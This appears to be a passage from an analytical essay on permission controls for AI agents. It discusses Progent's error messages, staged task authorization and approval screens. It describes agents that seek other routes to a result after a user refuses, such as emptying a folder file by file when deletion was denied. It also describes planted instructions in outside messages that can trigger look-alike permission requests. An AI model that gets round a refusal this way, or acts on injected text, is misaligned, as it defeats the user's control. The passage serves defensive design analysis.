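*Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to seek alternatives after a refusal. This is useful if the user objected to one tool, but not if the user objected to the result. Someone who refuses to let an agent delete a folder probably doesn't want it to empty the folder file by file. Progent's standard error message encourages the agent to try other tools or arguments, so Progent's policies have to cover every way to produce a forbidden result.

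Zhou and Zhang also propose authorizing a task in stages. The agent first receives enough access to gather information, such as by reading the to-do email and listing the available tools. It then proposes a plan, and the user approves any further permissions the plan needs. This fits the evidence that people pay more attention to plans than to single commands, and it keeps the agent from acting while it is still learning what the task involves.

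But the agent makes its proposal after it has read the outside text. A request for permission to email an accountant might come from the user's to-do list or from an instruction a stranger planted in another message. The two requests would look the same on the approval screen unless the software showed which message had prompted each one.
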